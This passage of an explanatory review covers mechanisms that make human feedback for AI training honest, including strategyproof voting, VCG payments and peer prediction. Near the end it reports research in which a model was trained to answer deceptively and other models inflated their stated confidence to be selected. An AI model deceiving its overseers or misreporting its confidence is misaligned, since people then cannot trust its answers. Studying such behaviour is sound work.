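where β is the weight they put on their own demonstration. Suppose rewards range from 0 to M, and every other dish is at least γ points worse than a person's favourite. Cooking another dish then costs at least β × γ points and can gain at most M. Honesty is therefore the best policy if β is greater than M/γ, whatever rule the assistant uses to combine the demonstrations. If rewards go up to 10 and the gap is 2, people's own lunches have to count more than five times as much as the assistant's dish.

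An earlier version of the paper, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), uses repetition instead. The assistant treats the dish each person cooks most often as their vote. To fake a vote, people have to cook something other than their favourite at least half the time. With the same numbers, nobody can gain from faking a vote once there are more than ten lunches.

Smaller consequences can still discourage misreporting. Suppose three people vote on three dishes, with ties broken at random, and each person's rewards for the dishes add up to 1. If one of the others votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, which gives you an average reward of 1/3. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so misreporting benefits you if your reward for that dish is more than 1/3. If you also have to eat the dish you vote for, that gain must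 exceed what you lose by giving up your favorite for your own lunch. With rewards of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss is 0.15, so you would vote honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that could make misreporting worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/9.

The condition on β can be hard to meet. In a simulated grid, the strategic demonstrator behaved honestly when β was above 100. People also put less weight on their own demonstration if the assistant will act many times afterwards, and a language model may hold millions of conversations after a labeller finishes.

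Honest demonstrations may not be enough either, since they reveal only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second dish has the highest total, but neither person would cook it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each person have each dish only once, so that their successive choices reveal their whole ranking.

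### Voting on one decision at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules by describing what a model does for people, instead of what its parameters are. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. Its impact vector has one number per feature, which measures how much the model's choices raise or lower that feature compared with tossing a coin:

impact = average of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (probability of choosing option 1 − ½).

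Suppose half the decisions are between two answers that differ by 2 units of detail, and the model picks the more detailed one 90% of the time. In the other half, the answers differ by 1 unit of friendliness, and the model picks the friendlier one 30% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, the impact on detail is ½ × 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the impact on friendliness is ½ × 1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.1. Somebody who values detail at 3 points per unit and friendliness at 1 therefore gains 3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1 points per decision.

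However many parameters the model has, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these few numbers. The set of possible impact vectors, which the paper calls impact space, is also convex, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is possible too. This lets the researchers use standard results from economics.

In one family of rules, called voting by issues, people vote separately on each decision. An extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it, and if everyone votes for the same option, the model always chooses it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof. Each decision has only two options, a person's vote on one decision doesn't affect the others, and their welfare is a sum over decisions, so an honest vote is always best.

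Majority voting and the random ballot belong to this family. A single model can reproduce the random ballot's effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as the developers like, by choosing each option with the right probability.

This also helps explain when ordinary RLHF gives people a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF has the same effect on welfare as picking a random labeller for each decision and copying their choice. This is a form of voting by issues, and so strategyproof, if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, but they can gain by exaggerating if their honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, somebody who prefers an answer by 1 point would honestly choose it 73% of the time, but they have more influence if they choose it every time.

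No single choice would look dishonest, but if everyone did this, the data would no longer show how strongly people feel. In the version of the 70–30 example with gains and losses a tenth as large, A would win 70% of comparisons instead of 45%, and the reward model would wrongly give A the higher score.

Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they study methods that choose the policy with the best estimated welfare. The result about pooled RLHF instead assumes that the model chooses between options with the probabilities it learned from the comparisons, on the same mix of questions. The last step of RLHF can make a model choose the higher-scoring answer much more often than those probabilities imply, in which case the result no longer applies.

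Voting by issues also ignores strength of preference. In the original 70–30 example, always choosing B is worth 1.15 points more per person than a coin toss. A random ballot chooses A 70% of the time, which is worth 0.46 points less than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random ballot can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case. But in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, it lost only a limited share of that welfare, because weak majorities did not face minorities with preferences as intense as in the worst case.

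The biggest limitation for language models is that an honest vote is proven to be always best only when there are two options. A model that writes an answer from scratch chooses among a vast number. The theory also requires fixed features that capture what people care about.

### Weighting labellers by their record

Developers can also check feedback against what happens later. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have labellers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The system takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model, and then learns from customers' experience which answer was better. It updates each labeller's weight by the rule

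new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how quickly inaccurate labellers lose influence. Suppose a labeller believes there is a 70% chance that the first answer is better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1 gives 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. An honest report therefore preserves the most weight on average.

Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which here means the system's total squared error minus that of the best single labeller. With a suitable α, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. With equal weights it doesn't, because the system never gives more weight to the more accurate labellers. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the weights came to reflect the labellers' accuracy.

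In this model, taking the median does not make labellers report truthfully, because they want influence rather than a particular result. Each hopes the system will pick their report, so they all end up reporting the same number, whether or not they believe it. A rule that is strategyproof for people with one motive may not be for people with another.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labellers would care more about the final policy than about their weight. They could build influence by answering honestly on questions they don't care about, then use it to misreport on one they do. The method also works only if the correct answer is eventually known. That is a reasonable assumption for a traffic prediction, but on a moral question, "correct" may just mean what most customers prefer, and labellers with minority views would then lose influence for reporting them honestly.

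*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) extends the approach to workers who may want either influence or payment, and reports better results than other methods on real-world datasets.

### Do people actually manipulate feedback?

Most of this work studies what a person could gain by misreporting strategically rather than how many people try. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, but lists these only as possibilities. Hao and Duan point to weather forecasters, who may deliberately overstate the chance of rain to gain influence. The argument for strategyproof training therefore rests mainly on incentives, with little direct evidence that labellers misreport strategically.

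Fickinger and colleagues describe one real case of users manipulating an AI system. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They sent it many extreme messages, much as Cara reported 2.0 to move an average. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where senders would have faced consequences for such messages. But the pranksters were talking to a public chatbot, so we can't infer much from this case about paid labellers comparing answers.

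Paid labellers probably have weaker motives to misreport. They may never use the model, they usually can't see what others report, and each is one of many. They seem more likely to rush the work than to try to change the model's values. A political campaign, or a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products, has more to gain and could recruit many people to give feedback.

Strategyproofness doesn't rule out manipulation by groups, because it covers only one person misreporting alone. The median still limits what a small group can do. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people agree to report 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They can raise the average by as much as 0.1, but the median moves only from the 50th percentile of the other 900 people's reports to about the 56th. The median also limits the effect of careless raters and automated accounts, so a developer might want to use it even if nobody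 misreports strategically.

A rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores people who really do feel strongly. With a thousand paid labellers and no sign of an organised campaign, it seems unwise to lose information about how strongly people feel in order to prevent misreports that may be rare. Such a rule makes more sense for a public feedback button on a chatbot that discusses elections.

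## Can payments make honest feedback worthwhile?

Strategyproof rules like the median and voting by issues ignore how strongly people feel, so people have no reason to exaggerate. With payments, a mechanism can take strength of preference into account, because anyone whose report changes the result has to pay for the change.

The standard way to make honest feedback worthwhile through payments is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which combines ideas that three economists published between 1961 and 1973. Each party reports what each option is worth to it in money. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total and charges each party the loss that its report imposes on the others.

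Suppose three groups share a model and have to choose between policies X and Y. One group values X at 5, and the other two value Y at 3 each, so Y wins by 6 to 5. If either Y group were absent, X would win by 5 to 3. The other two groups would then get a total value of 5 instead of 3, so each Y group pays the difference of 2. The X group pays nothing because it didn't change the result.

The X group could win by claiming that X is worth 7 to it. But the other two groups would then lose 6 points between them, so the X group would pay 6 for something worth 5. A Y group can't lower its payment by claiming less, either. It pays 2 whenever its report makes Y win, and if it claims less than 2, X wins.

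To see why this works in general, write a party's net result as

its own value + the others' reported value − the most the others could have had without it.

The party can't affect the last term, so it wants the option that maximises its own true value plus what the others reported. If the party is honest, the mechanism picks that option. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this to a reward in reinforcement learning that an agent can't game because its action doesn't enter the subtracted term.

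The Y groups' 4 points have to go to somebody else, such as the company training the model. If the mechanism refunded what each group paid, groups could again exaggerate at no cost. The payments also may not cover the cost of training. If all three groups wanted Y, for example, nobody would pay anything.

### Several groups, one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores possible answers. The scores can't be negative, and each group's highest score is 1 (or, in another version, its scores add up to 1). The company then trains the model to maximise

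sum over groups of (size × average reward) − penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Each group pays the difference between how well the other groups would have done if training had ignored that group and how well they do with the actual model. Both amounts include the drift penalty.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can gain by misreporting in most circumstances. For example, if it likes some answers more than others but gives even its least favourite a positive score, it can gain by lowering that score. Suppose Ana and Ben are each a group of one. Ana values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.5, and Ben values them the other way round. The starting model gives both answers equally often, and the penalty is the KL divergence with β = 0.25.

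| Ana's reported score for B | How often the model gives A | Value to Ana | Payment | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (true) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 88% | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Ana pays something even when she is honest, because the model would have favoured B without her feedback. If she exaggerates, she gets a model she likes better, but her payment rises by more than she gains.

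The proof covers misreports of both rewards and group size. It requires an objective that is a sum over groups, so this payment doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which considers only the group that does worst. It also assumes that groups care only about the value they get minus what they pay, and that training finds the best model. If the reward models used in training differ from the reported ones by at most ε for any answer, a group can gain at most 2 × size × ε by misreporting its rewards. For a group of 1,000 people and errors of up to 0.01, that is at most 20 points, compared with 1,000 for a perfect model.

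Calculating the payments exactly takes a lot of computation, because the company needs to know which model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the company owing money to a group.

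The researchers tested the mechanism with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other task, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high general quality. A group could overstate its size or misreport its rewards to oppose what the other group liked. Both kinds of misreport produced a model that the group valued more, but after payments honesty was best in every case. The researchers chose the final model from a short list of blends instead of training a new one each time, so finding the best option was easy. The experiment shows that, without payments, simple misreports can benefit a group with real models, but it doesn't test whether people would respond to the payments.

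### Paying to influence an answer

When the best outcome is too hard to find, VCG no longer guarantees honesty. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) addresses this problem for advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's replies, where searching every possible reply is impossible. Its mechanism, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, favoring those that the advertisers value and that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to say. The payments are based on the same candidates, so advertisers do best by reporting their preferences honestly, even if all the candidates are poor.

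Suppose there are two candidate replies, each with a 50% chance of being chosen if an advertiser takes no part. The first is worth 1 to the advertiser and the second is worth 0. With the mechanism's main setting at 1, an honest report raises the first reply's chance to 73% for a payment of 0.11, so the advertiser's expected value after payment is 0.62. If the advertiser claims that the first reply is worth 2, that reply's chance rises to 88%, but the payment rises to 0.33 and the expected value after payment falls to 0.55.

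Soumalias and colleagues ran 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each. When the model writing the candidates knew about the advertisers, the auction came close to the estimated optimum with 20 candidates. In an earlier design, the token auction, advertisers bid on each successive word or piece of a word. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the condition for honest bidding to be best there: a higher bid must always move the result towards what the bidder wants. Soumalias and colleagues object that advertisers can still manipulate the token auction by misreporting which words they prefer, and that an advertiser might pay for most of a sentence only for the next word to be "not".

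Users don't bid in MOSAIC. The mechanism represents their interests only by keeping replies close to what the ordinary chatbot would say. Advertisers who stay out can also end up worse off, because their competitors still influence the reply.

These mechanisms need numerical values, which people may find hard to give. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) estimates the values from comparisons instead. In its example, an electricity company pays households to adjust their heating when the grid is under strain. Households say which of two adjustments they prefer, and the company fits a Bradley-Terry model to each household's answers, then uses VCG to set the adjustments and payments. The most a household can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. In a simulation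 with 1,000 comparisons, a household gained at most 0.03 by overstating its costs, compared with 0.22 when the company simply paid households their estimated costs.

The method assumes that the company knows how consistent each household's choices are. A mistake about this would distort the comparison between households, whereas in IRL it was harmless because it rescaled all of one person's rewards equally.

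### Raters who don't try

Payments might also discourage raters from rushing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, raters will answer at random to save effort. A company can check for this on questions with known answers, but not on questions like which of two poems is better.

One option is to check for carelessness directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people answers from two models, one of them known to be better. A rater who often prefers the worse model's answers probably isn't paying attention, though they might just have unusual taste.

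Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without needing to know which answers are right. The simplest version would pay each rater $1 for agreeing with another rater. If honest raters agree 80% of the time, they earn 80 cents per question on average. But if everyone always picks the first answer, they each earn $1 per question without reading anything.

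*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) fixes this by adding a penalty for agreeing with a different rater. Suppose you compare answers A and B. The mechanism finds a third answer, C, and two other raters, one who compared C with B and one who compared C with A. Each of you reports whether the first answer in your pair is better. You gain $2 if your report matches the first rater's and lose $2 if it matches the second's.

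If you prefer A to B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so other people are more likely to prefer C to B than C to A. If you honestly report "first", you will tend to match the rater you want to match and differ from the other.

For example, suppose everyone ranks the answers in the same order, but you know only that A is above B. The three possible rankings are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C beats B in two of them and beats A in one. On average, you earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 67 cents, by reporting honestly and lose the same amount by reporting the opposite. If everyone always says "first", the bonus and the penalty cancel out and nobody earns anything. The mechanism can add $2 to every payment so that raters never owe money, without changing which report is best.

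Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people's comparisons are noisy readings of a shared ranking, as they are in the Bradley-Terry model with one set of scores. If the others are honest, anyone who isn't will earn less on average. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to always say "first", because nobody can do better alone when the others' answers contain no information. But this pays less than honesty. Raters who all report the opposite of what they think earn as much as honest ones. The proof doesn't rule out better-paid equilibria in which different raters follow different strategies, but these would take complicated coordination.

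The researchers tested the payments on existing data, so nobody was paid. In one dataset, 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. With their real rankings, more than 75% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Someone who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less. The researchers had chosen fairly similar people, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, but they report that the mechanism also worked with a less selective sample.

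A second test used a version for social networks, which rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. On data from the music site Last.fm about who listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random ones almost nothing. Neither test shows whether the payments would make a bored rater read more carefully, and the theory doesn't cover this because it leaves out the effort of forming an opinion.

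Another gap is that the usual guarantees concern average scores, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. If a platform gives a bonus only to raters above some threshold, a dishonest strategy whose scores are lower on average but vary more might pay better than honesty. They designed a mechanism for yes-or-no questions in which honesty remains best under a wide range of payment rules that reward higher scores.

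### The minority's incentive

Peer prediction works badly when people want different things. Suppose 70% of raters share one ranking and the other 30% have the reverse. A rater in the minority who prefers A to B will usually be matched against people with the opposite ranking. In the example above, this rater would lose an average of 27 cents by reporting honestly and gain 27 cents by reporting the opposite. Anyone who knows they are in the minority therefore has a reason to report the majority's view.

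Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that their assumption may fail for political opinions and other polarised questions. A company could match each rater only with people who share that rater's views, but it would need to know those views first. The method is better suited to questions where people are judging the same thing, such as which of two summaries is clearer.

### Games that elicit answers from models

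Researchers also use these payments to get truthful answers from language models. The payments are numbers in an algorithm, and the games elicit models' judgements about facts, not people's values.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have one model answer questions while three others judge whether each answer is correct. An algorithm adjusts the judges' verdicts over ten rounds to increase their rewards. To calculate the reward for a pair of judges, it splits the questions into two halves and counts the verdicts in each:

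(both say correct × both say incorrect) − (only the first says correct × only the second says correct).

It then multiplies the scores for the two halves. If each half has four questions, and two judges agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect, each half scores 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. The reward is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge calls every answer correct, the score is 0, so judges earn a reward for agreeing only if they also distinguish between answers.

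On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the judges' majority vote was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which is doubtful here because two of the three judges came from the same Qwen family of models and could share mistakes.

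In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to train models. A small model estimates how likely another model's answer is, before and after seeing the answer being scored. If the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the score is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. Training on these scores then restored most of its lost accuracy, although the small model had only 135 million parameters. The paper leaves collusion between models as an open problem.

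A reward for accuracy may not outweigh other incentives. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average when higher confidence would get them selected for a task. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half the models still raised their stated confidence enough to be selected.

### What a price leaves out

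Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical", and using them for values raises deeper objections. VCG measures what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose the two Y groups have half as much money as before, so each would pay only 1.5. X now wins by 5 to 3, even though everyone is honest and cares about the outcome as much as before. This may be acceptable when advertisers compete for attention, but it is hard to defend for a model that serves the public. Peer prediction largely avoids this objection because its payments reward work and don't buy influence.

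People may be unable to put a price on some values. The job seeker from earlier, who couldn't rank two jobs even after one employer added £500, would have no honest number to report. Somebody who thinks a model should never reveal a stranger's home address might refuse to name a price for allowing it, and the stranger may not take part. VCG also needs each party to have stable values. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that VCG can fail for AI agents whose preferences depend on the prompt's wording, because an agent may then do better by misreporting.

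Groups can also cheat together. In the first example, the two Y groups could each claim that Y is worth 6. Y would then win even if either group were absent, so neither would have to pay. The trick would work even if Y were worth only 1 to each of them. A single group could do the same by registering as two. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, since raters who know each other can agree on what to report. Matching raters with strangers makes this harder, and including questions with known answers would expose a group that always says "first".

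A common reply to the objection about wealth is to give everyone the same budget of artificial credits. Suppose ten people each have 100 credits to spend on ten decisions, and the side that spends more on a decision wins it. Seven of them each gain 1 point from option A on every decision, so they each spend 10 credits per decision, for a total of 70 on each one. The other three each lose 10 points from A on the same decision and don't care about the rest. They spend all 300 of their credits on that decision and win it, which is better for the group as a whole.

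But credits are worthless outside the mechanism, so the proof that honesty is best no longer applies. With a single decision, people would have no reason to hold back any credits. With several, the best way to spend credits depends on what others will do, and people may save them by pretending not to care about decisions they expect to win anyway. Equal budgets also prevent people who care more overall from showing it. If the three people lost 10 points from A on every decision, they would have to spread their credits too. They would then lose all ten decisions by 70 credits to 30, even though each decision would take a total of 30 points from them and give the other seven a total of only 7.
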